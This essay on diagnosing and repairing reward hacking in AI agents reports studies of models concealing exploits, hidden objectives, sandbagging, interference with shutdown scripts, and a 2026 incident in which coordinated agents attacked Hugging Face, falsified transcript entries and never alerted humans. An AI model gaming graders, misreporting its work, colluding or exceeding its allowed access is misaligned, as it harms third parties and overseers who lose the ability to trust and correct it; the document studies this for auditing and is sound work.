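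The researchers could match 552 runs with the rule to runs without it on the same data. In 337 of these pairs the agent hacked without the rule, and in 282 of the 337 it also hacked with it. The rule had more effect on what agents wrote than on whether they hacked. Among the 238 pairs with usable labels in which the agent hacked both times, the share that questioned the method rose from 9.7 percent without the rule to 26.5 percent with it. In about 63 runs the agent read the rule, wrote that its method was questionable and submitted it anyway. Misreading the task is a poor explanation for those runs, though it may explain others in which the agent didn't connect the rule with what it was doing.

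An earlier trial by the same team, in which agents trained a small language model to do well on a test, had a different result. The standard instructions include specific rules, such as not training on the test questions, and agents didn't cheat in any of the four runs with these rules. When the team deleted the four rules against particular cheats, agents cheated in four out of five runs. This is weak evidence because the runs also differed in length and in the model being trained. A rule against one concrete act may be easier to apply than a general rule against misleading scores.

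Ambiguous instructions can lead a model to behave in a way that looks like self-preservation. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a script that was about to turn off their computer before they had finished a set of maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested a simpler explanation than self-preservation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read the reasoning of one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was trying to finish the problems because it took them to be its main job. When they added a statement that allowing the shutdown had priority, the interference stopped in Gemini 2.5 Pro and in two OpenAI models.

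Palisade's researchers later reported that several models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to, and that the result depended on the instruction's wording strength and its position in the prompt. This is compatible with Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result, since a clarification can work in some models and settings and fail in others. Their result is what we would expect if the model had misread its instructions, but a model that noticed the conflict and then obeyed the clearer order would have behaved the same way. They favour misreading because of the reasoning they read, so their conclusion depends on how far that reasoning can be trusted.

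An agent can also understand its instructions and be wrong about how the grader works, as agents were in an incident in July 2026.

### Whether to believe the agent

Agents often don't admit to an exploit in their written reasoning. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four coding models with a grader that the models could fool, then checked whether the models' reasoning disclosed each confirmed hack. Two of the models hid the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30 percent of cases. The other two did so in nearly all cases, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment.

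Most of this was omission, which is hard to interpret because an agent that knows it is cheating may leave that out, while an agent acting from habit would have nothing to report. Hu and colleagues questioned one model further and found that it could still identify such methods as reward hacks, but when it assessed its own use of them, it described them as a way to prevent reward hacking. So it had the relevant knowledge in some form but did not apply it to itself.

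Researchers have tried to build lie detectors for language models, but a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to make a false statement may have come to believe it, or may produce it as a conditioned reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said.

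Their own method was to look for signs of the belief in unrelated tasks. They trained one model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny having any such belief. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asked directly about their gender, it said it didn't know. The feminine forms suggest that the model held the belief, because a habit of denial alone would not have changed the grammar.

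Investigators could apply the same approach to an exploit by showing the agent two solutions it didn't write, one honest and one that fools the grader, and asking it to predict their scores. A correct prediction would show that the agent can work out what the grader rewards, but not that it used this knowledge when it wrote its own solution.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs they had checked in this way. Three of the detectors don't read the model's reasoning. Their median accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.5 is chance. The fourth, which reads the reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had deliberately chosen models that revealed their beliefs in their reasoning. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what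 a model believes.

Trying to make a model more honest can mislead investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) adjusted models' internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. The models then often confessed to faults they didn't have, and investigators who relied on these answers did worse than those who just chatted with the model.

### Searching for a hidden objective

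The most direct way to test whether investigators can find out what a model has learned is to give them a model with a hidden objective that someone else knows. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trained a language model to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

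The model had dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into recipes, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To win, a team had to discover the motive behind all of them, which was to do whatever reward models were thought to score highly. This is a harder version of the problem in the *Diplomacy* diary, where an investigator has to decide whether several strange behaviours have a common source.

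According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the three teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed. Game players who have only a video and no disassembly are in a similar position to the fourth team. The training data can contain the cause itself, and someone who finds it there doesn't have to infer it from behaviour.

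Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can replace them and that researchers can run as often as they like. It can chat with the model, search the training data and examine the model's internal activity. The investigator found the objective in only 13 percent of attempts, and it tended to stick to an early idea. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the figure to 42 percent. If attempts are independent, just four would include at least one success 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so recognising the right answer among the wrong ones was probably much of the difficulty.

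In May 2026 the company tried the same game without the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain real information about the activity.

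| Investigator | Training data available? | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Yes | All three |
| One human team | No | No |
| One AI investigator | Yes | 13% of attempts |
| Many AI investigators, findings pooled | Yes | 42% |
| AI investigator with the translation tool | No | 12–15% |
| AI investigator with other tools | No | Under 3% |

The tool made success at least four times as likely, though it still failed in most attempts. Its descriptions can also be wrong. In one case it reported a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Investigators can catch this error by checking the text, but they can't check statements about the model's motives this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

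*AuditBench* is the broadest follow-up. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, using four training methods for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and let an AI investigator make ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0 percent. Ten guesses is generous, because someone repairing a real agent would have to choose which one to act on.

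The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and 22.2 percent for the hardest, which had learned from examples and had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The higher figure is probably too optimistic for agents that pick up exploits by trial and error, because they have no written description to leak.

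One of the 14 behaviours was an agent exploit. When these models met an impossible programming problem, they wrote code that returned the expected test answers and presented it as a full solution. A tool for reading the models' internal activity gave the investigator a good clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming contests. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and did not try an impossible problem. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this kind of failure repeatedly, and concluded that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one.

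To improve models' self-reports, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that made each model describe its behaviour correctly. They tested the add-on on models not used in its training. A replica of the Marks model reported 16 of 52 odd behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it. The model had not learned one of the 16 directly, so that behaviour is hard to explain as a rewarded habit. But the reports never included the objective that connected the behaviours, so accurate self-reports can still leave out the root cause.

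On *AuditBench*, the add-on led to success in 59 percent of attempts. Shenoy and colleagues give 53 percent for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for theirs, so the add-on's lead may be very small.

In all these games, the investigators knew there was something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models alongside three saboteurs in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model, although nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

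Hindsight is another problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which investigators tried to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Several methods looked promising after the investigators learned which models these were, but the researchers caution that this is weak evidence that the methods would have worked beforehand. Someone who already knows how an agent cheated will also find hints of it throughout the transcript. A fairer test is to mix that transcript with ordinary ones and give them to a colleague who doesn't know the answer.

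### PAIRED

Investigators have less evidence when no part of the system uses language. In PAIRED, an adversary sets tasks for two agents, and its reward is the first agent's score minus the second's. If both agents score 50, the reward is 0. If the adversary stiffens the robot's joint only for the second agent, and that agent's score falls to 10, the reward is 40, although neither agent has learned anything useful.

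This explains why training would favour unequal treatment, but the researchers never fully determined how the adversary told the agents apart. It may have recognised them from the robot's state alone. Dharna and colleagues also suggest that the first agent, which gained from a wider gap too, might have learned to return to states that the adversary could identify. Both programs would then have contributed to the exploit, and it might come back if researchers retrained only the adversary.

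The misreading explanation doesn't apply here, because nobody gave the programs any instructions to misread. Researchers could test the other possibilities with two experiments. First, they could start the second agent in positions that the first one usually occupies. If the joint loosens, the adversary is responding to the position rather than to another cue, such as which agent goes first. They could then train a new first agent with a joint whose resistance never changes. If the new agent doesn't favor those positions, the original probably went there for the help it received.

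## Investigate when the records are vast and partly unreliable

Unlike the programs in PAIRED, which left no written reasoning, OpenAI's agents in July 2026 left far more of it than anyone could read, and some of their records were false.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tests, to measure how well two of its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it succeeded. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this about a week later.

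OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises.

### More than anyone could read

The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take more than six days to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. One investigator could have spent the entire visit reading part of a single transcript.

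They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the reading. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised their rate limit for the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, Sol picked out the relevant entries in every transcript and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read the passages the analysts recommended and others chosen at random.

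They also traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, because a message often made little sense alone. For example, they first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage of a group project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had seen the time. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100, they would place step 60 at 10:10. To test this method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the tests mostly covered stretches where the neighbouring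 times were close together, which are easier to estimate.

### Checking for missing records

OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which could miss anything nobody had thought to search for. On their second visit, the investigators tested this selection by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three.

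Three out of 15 is 20 percent, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and identified who wrote a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the transcripts held only roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

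OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which was meant to include every agent that had used the main board that week. The investigators drew another 100 messages and had an AI analyst look for the exact action that produced each one:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
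| Did not find the agent | 1 |

(A more detailed breakdown gives seven messages in the middle row, perhaps because it counts one twice.) Most of the missing actions came after a transcript broke off, or during a period that a computer reset had erased.

One agent in the sample of 100 was missing, so the true rate of missing agents is below about 4.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, which is slightly more than this sample alone can support. Because many transcripts have gaps, they estimate that the collection holds a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

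This check covers only what agents posted on the main board. It would not reveal a missing agent that read messages without posting any, or that communicated elsewhere. It also depends on an AI analyst to match messages correctly. It was still well worth doing, because the early test showed that the investigators had only a minority of the evidence. They did not discover that agents had falsified entries in their transcripts until they had the larger collection.

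### What the agents thought the grader would do

Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could apparently have submitted these flags for full marks, but they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist.

The agents believed that the grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. They had good reason to think so, because their instructions warned that other methods would fail and they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. But as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version never checked how an agent got its flag.

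| | The grader OpenAI apparently used | The grader the agents expected |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flag correct? | Checks | Checks |
| How did the agent get it? | Doesn't check | Reads the transcript to find out |
| Easiest way to pass an impossible task | Submit the flag | Make it look as though the agent got the flag properly |

The agents' behaviour makes sense only if we know what they expected of the grader. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, and they called agents that had seen it "poisoned". Someone who had read only the grader's code would not know why an agent would avoid the right answer. Investigators therefore need to reconstruct what the agent believed about the grader as well as how the grader worked. They can look for evidence of those beliefs in the agent's instructions, the documents it read and its written reasoning.

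The false belief survived partly because it was hard to test. OpenAI's system shut each agent down after it submitted an answer, so an agent normally couldn't report back on how the grader had handled its answer. Children with wrong theories about the invisible walls in *Super Mario 64* could test them by jumping again.

The attack on Hugging Face came out of this effort. The agents hoped to find records of other attempts at ExploitGym that would reveal how the grader worked. To examine their motives, the investigators had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and list all the reasons each agent gave:

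| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had been told to hack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Nearly as many agents mentioned solutions as mentioned the grader, so this list doesn't show which motive came first. When the analyst picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. They also consider the two motives hard to separate, because an agent could have wanted another agent's records for some reason other than copying its solution.

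OpenAI's own technical report instead says that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. The investigators' explanation fits the order of events better. The agents could already produce the flags when they attacked, and many were convinced that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), but those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A real solution would still have helped with any task that had one, so some agents may well have had both motives.

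The agents were wrong about the grader, but in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that they often recognised that their actions were unintended. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." In the whole collection, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none of these agents did so.

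To help the group, some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, sometimes after other agents had pressed them to volunteer. An investigator who read one of these transcripts in isolation, and assumed that every agent wanted only its own reward, would struggle to explain this behavior. The messages partly explain it, since agents that thought they were "poisoned" believed they had little left to lose.

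The best test of whether the false belief caused the attempts to fool the grader would be to run the agents again and tell half of them that nobody would check how they got the flag. If it did, the agents told this should submit their flags and stop. The investigators couldn't run this test on the internal research model that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack used, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had all the agents' reasoning but, like the players who studied DOTA_Teabag's jump, couldn't make the original event happen again.

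### Falsified entries

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained entries that misreported a command or its result. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents did this so that they could show the grader a false history. They made little effort to change their written reasoning, where they often discussed the falsification openly.

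All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out larger falsifications that left no trace, but they would expect to have seen some intermediate cases if agents had got that far. This is reasonable, especially since the agents usually announced their successes on the board, but the investigators didn't search the board thoroughly for such an announcement.

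OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but the investigators found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. To resolve this kind of conflict, an investigator needs to know which program wrote each log and whether the agents could interfere with it.

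The record of the message board may also have been altered. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, and the investigators never saw one succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained permissions that probably made deletion much easier. If OpenAI had saved regular copies somewhere the agents couldn't reach, the investigators could have compared them.

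The board and the transcripts recorded many of the same events, which helped. To hide a message completely, an agent would have had to change the board, its own transcript, and the transcript of every agent that had read the message. Investigators should look for records that overlap like this and trust a log less if it is the only evidence of what an agent did.

### Using AI analysts

In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that the investigators needed AI to cover so much material and warned that relying on it could weaken their findings.

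Some of the analysts' errors were ordinary. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. The first search for deception missed all the falsified entries. A later search found the 96 transcripts but missed at least one more agent that had done the same thing. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check.

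The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst that wrote this up didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

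This may have been poor judgement, but the investigators couldn't rule out something worse. Copies of Sol made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack and had cooperated with other agents in work they knew to be off limits. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of an analyst lying, but they are not confident that they would have caught one. Their findings are most reliable where the evidence is easy to check, such as which agent and action were behind a particular message. The findings are less reliable on how common a motive was, because that depends on many small judgements by the same model.

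Investigators could estimate how many falsified transcripts they have missed by having two analysts search separately. Suppose the first finds 96 and the second finds 80, with 60 on both lists. The second has found 60 of the first one's 96, or 62.5 percent. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 80 are 62.5 percent of the total, which would be about 128. The two lists together contain 116, so both analysts have missed about 12. This estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same things, as two copies of one model probably would. A second model from another company would be better, and investigators could also mix in some transcripts with known falsifications to see how many each analyst finds.

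### How independent the investigation was

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation for it to be called independent. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It supplied all the data and the credit to analyse them, and it will decide whether to invite the same people next time. The agreed list of seven questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Some critics thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they couldn't get fuller records of events before July.

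Wijk and colleagues answer some of this. They took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their "substantive claims and conclusions". They also point out that OpenAI invited them back twice, answered their questions and gave them much more data than it had at first.

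The outside investigators' results give some reason to believe them. They tested OpenAI's first selection of transcripts and found it badly incomplete, and they contradict the company on both the agents' motives and the falsified records. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew, and found the outside report far more revealing. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents, while Hugging Face's account includes lines of code and evidence from its systems.

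The critics have a stronger case about what the investigation left out. For example, OpenAI reports that agents were already leaving each other messages during training in May. OpenAI thinks they learned to do this partly because it had trained them to cooperate through an official tool. This explanation may be right, but the outside investigators had no chance to check it. Readers also can't check the statement that OpenAI removed nothing important, because they can't see what it removed.

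### What laboratories could borrow from speedrunners

Speedrunners can investigate a disputed glitch without anyone's permission. A submission to TASVideos combines an input file with a written explanation, and anyone can check one against the other. This work can continue for years after a run is finished. In 2026, oddboo explained one of the strangest steps in the 41.68-second run of *Super Mario World* from 2019. MrWint was also able to check Koziel's analysis of *Dragster* independently, and found a missing detail by taking the program apart again.

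Speedrunners also publish what they don't know. Ukikipedia keeps a list of unsolved glitches, and when pannenkoek2012 offered a $1,000 bounty, he specified which puzzle he wanted solved and what evidence he would accept. This openness doesn't guarantee that mistakes will be found quickly. Groobo's *Diablo* video was public for fifteen years before anyone showed that it was impossible, and the hunt for Barrier Skip attracted many fake videos. But the evidence was still available when somebody finally had a reason to look.

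Laboratories could copy some of these practices more easily than others:

| Speedrunners' practice | What a laboratory could do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Public input files | Publish the actions and the environment for harmless exploits | For an attack, the actions may include working methods and stolen passwords |
| Written explanations | Describe the conditions, the cause and the evidence for each exploit | Details may reveal how the company trains its models |
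| Wikis and lists of unsolved glitches | Keep a shared catalogue, including cases nobody can explain | Companies may not want to publicise failures or unrepaired faults |
| Bounties | Pay outsiders to reproduce an exploit or find an error in the analysis | Outsiders need a safe copy of the environment and often the model |
| Many people rerunning the same game | Let several teams study the same saved model and records | The model may be secret or dangerous, and the work is expensive |

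Secrecy is a serious obstacle in this case. OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, because publishing more might reveal how it trains its models. A company can also have good reasons to lock away a model that has just taken part in an attack, but none of these reasons requires it to keep everything from everyone.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that companies publish incident reports with sensitive material removed, and keep the full records needed to reconstruct a run for investigators who ask for them. After a severe incident, investigators could work on site with the same version of the model. OpenAI did some of this by sharing the agents' original reasoning, but it didn't provide the time of each action or access to the main model. Ezell and colleagues point out that companies have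 little incentive to share some of what they find, so a voluntary system may leave out the most embarrassing cases.

A second team could check the findings for less than $400,000, because it wouldn't have to repeat everything. It could trace its own sample of 100 messages, or have people read the 100 transcripts behind the table of motives and compare their labels with the AI analyst's. Even reading only the part of each transcript where the agent joined the attack would test the most important finding.

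A laboratory could also build a harmless copy of the situation for anyone to use. It would contain an impossible task, an easy way to find the right answer by another method, and a grader that checks only the answer. Experimenters would tell half the agents that the grader also checks the method, and tell the other half the truth. Sol is publicly available, so outsiders could run this experiment without the secret model, the stolen passwords or the original transcripts. It would show whether a false belief about the grader can make a similar agent try to hide how it got its answer, though it wouldn't prove why the internal model attacked Hugging Face.

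## Repair the fault and test again

Once investigators know the cause of an exploit, they can change the reward, the environment or the training, and the cause usually determines which. If the agent earned points for the wrong thing, as in *CoastRunners*, the reward has to change. If it used a bug, fixing the bug is generally safer than penalizing the agent for using it, because a penalty works only when somebody detects the exploit and sets the penalty high enough. Changing the training leaves the fault in place but changes what the agent learns from it, for example by discarding the runs in which it cheated. This is mainly useful for faults nobody can fully remove, such as the blind spots of a language model that grades essays.

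Sometimes the fault is that the grader can't see enough to judge correctly. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched a robot hand through a camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to see. Penalising the agent for false grasps would not have worked, because the people judging couldn't recognise them.

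### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, in which two teams of agents played in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps they could move and lock in place. On each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. A game lasted 240 steps, and neither team scored during the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

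According to Dharna and colleagues, the arena had no boundary in early versions. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The researchers put walls around the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. Baker and colleagues report a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

Whether such a penalty works depends on how often it applies. A hider can earn at most 144 points in a game, so one that runs away could still finish with 134 after a single 10-point deduction. If the deduction applies on every step outside, the hider has a net loss of at least 9 points per step, so running away is never worthwhile.

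Accounts of this exploit differ. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, reports that without the penalty, hiders ran off only "in rare cases", and took a box with them rather than a wall. The two accounts may describe different versions, since running away would have been much harder once the arena had walls.

With that exploit gone, the teams developed a series of strategies and counter-strategies:

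| Games played, approximately | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box |
| Later | Hiders lock the boxes before they build |

A seeker climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box and grabbed it. Agents could push themselves without touching the ground, so the seeker could then ride the box to the shelter. A person standing on a crate can't do this because they need something outside the crate to push against.

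Locking the boxes was a counter-strategy that left the fault in place. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. A repair would let agents push themselves only when something solid supported them. It would have to count ramps as support, because agents were meant to climb them, but exclude any box the agent was holding.

The hiders also found that they could get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the arena at just the right angle. The ramp went through the wall, and the seekers could no longer reach it. The boundary was meant to keep agents in, and penalizing agents that leave doesn't stop them from pushing ramps out.

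### The StarCraft agents

The *StarCraft II* battle exercises had one fault in the reward and another in the environment. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the exercises with a standard reward that gives points for damage, kills and winning. Researchers can instead choose a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The standard reward led to the shield exploit, in which agents let enemy shields recover and then damaged them again. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the exercises, explains that the reward is scaled so that a battle's total should be at most 20, but shield recovery can push it higher. If the enemy's health and shields, plus the bonuses, add up to 1,000 points, agents earn 1 extra point of reward for every 50 points of shield they destroy a second time. A total above 20 is a warning sign that is easy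 to check, although some recovery can also happen when agents aren't using the exploit.

One way to repair this reward is to subtract points when a shield recovers. Destroying 50 points of shield would earn 1 point, letting it recover would lose 1, and destroying it again would earn 1. The agents would finish with 1 point, the same as if they had destroyed it once.

The other exploit appeared in runs without points for damage, where agents ran out of bounds and left the fighting to the game's built-in AI. The researchers changed the boundary to stop it. Out of a similar concern, Samvelyan and colleagues stopped the agents' units from automatically returning fire, so that the agents would have to find their own tactics.

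Accounts differ on which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents began leaving the area after the researchers had fixed the shield exploit. But Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told them the agents left in "the first experiments" without the extra rewards, which could mean the first experiments of all or only the first without those rewards.

The two rewards probably exposed two separate faults, and closing one loophole is unlikely to have driven the agents to the other. When only winning counts, letting shields recover earns nothing, so a repair to the damage reward would have made no difference to those runs. The shield repair seems to have been incomplete, since *SMAClite* describes totals above 20 as still possible four years after the exercises came out.

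### Repairs that cause new glitches

A correction can cause a glitch. Several of the Mario glitches that Forward and colleagues classified come from code that adjusts Mario's position. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, the game pushes Mario out of walls to keep him from getting stuck, but it does so late enough to allow the wall jump.

Removing a rule can also have surprising effects. Simulated walking robots usually have to start again if their body drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who removed this rule to see what other ways of walking an agent would find. The agent fell over at once and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Before developers delete an old rule, they should find out what it has been preventing.

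Speedrunners can study a repair by comparing versions of a game. In the original *Super Mario 64*, each long jump multiplies Mario's speed by 1.5, and the game caps the result at 48. Backward speed is negative, so it never reaches this cap, and the game has no separate cap for it. A player who keeps long-jumping backwards, usually on stairs, can build up enough speed to pass through locked doors. If Mario lost no speed between jumps, ten jumps would take him from −16 to about −923.

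The trick doesn't work in the revised version that Nintendo released in Japan in 1997. Players' reconstruction of the source code marks the lines that differ between versions. In the revised version, an added check sets Mario's speed to zero if he lands from a long jump while moving backwards. The check prevents him from carrying the speed into the next jump, but the one-sided limit is still there.

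Developers can use the same method to find which change introduced an exploit. They replay the saved actions on a version from the middle of the environment's history, then repeat this on the half that must contain the change until only one change remains. With 64 candidate versions, this takes six replays.

### How to test a repair

The easiest test is to replay the saved exploit in the repaired environment. It should fail at the step predicted from the diagnosis. If a recording of box surfing fails only because the box now starts slightly further to the left, the replay doesn't show whether the repair works. A better test is to put an agent on top of a box that it is holding, apply the force, and check that neither moves.

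The next step is to look for variants, starting from the cause rather than the actions used in the original exploit. For example, after deleting a project's history, the investigator should search the build folders for copies of the finished fix. For box surfing, it would make sense to try the same push while holding a ramp.

Investigators should then retrain the agent from a copy saved before the exploit appeared. An agent that already relies on the exploit may keep trying it, so its behavior is weak evidence of what a new agent would discover. One retraining is rarely enough. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model on programming problems with a known loophole. On their easiest set of problems, only 60 percent of runs ended in hacking even when nobody tried to prevent it.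 At that rate, a repair that did nothing would pass one retraining 40 percent of the time, three in a row 6.4 percent of the time, and four in a row 2.6 percent of the time.

The retraining also has to last long enough for later exploits to appear. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the final strategy in hide-and-seek. Their standard setup took 34 hours to reach that strategy. At the same speed, it would have needed about four days to reach box surfing, so a two-day run would have missed it.

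Finally, investigators need to check that the agent can still do the task honestly, since a repair that makes the task impossible also removes the exploit. The best comparison is with an agent trained without the fault from the start.

### Planted exploits

These tests are easier when researchers know where the exploits are. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* describes 21 text games, each with a small file system containing planted exploits. Software flags an agent that opens a forbidden file or uses a planted bug, so nobody has to interpret the transcript. In the Wordle game, for example, if a player enters a word that is too short, the program fills in the missing letters correctly.

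Twelve models played five series of three games in each environment:

| Planted exploit | Average share of series in which models used it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden file with the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| File showing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| File that lets the agent change what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

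A model that avoids one exploit may still use another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited bugs in 28 percent of series. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of series but tampered with what the opponent read in only 5.7 percent. A repair that works for one kind of exploit therefore needs to be tested separately on other kinds.

In further experiments with five models, harder games generally led to more hacking, so a repair that passes on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but didn't eliminate them.

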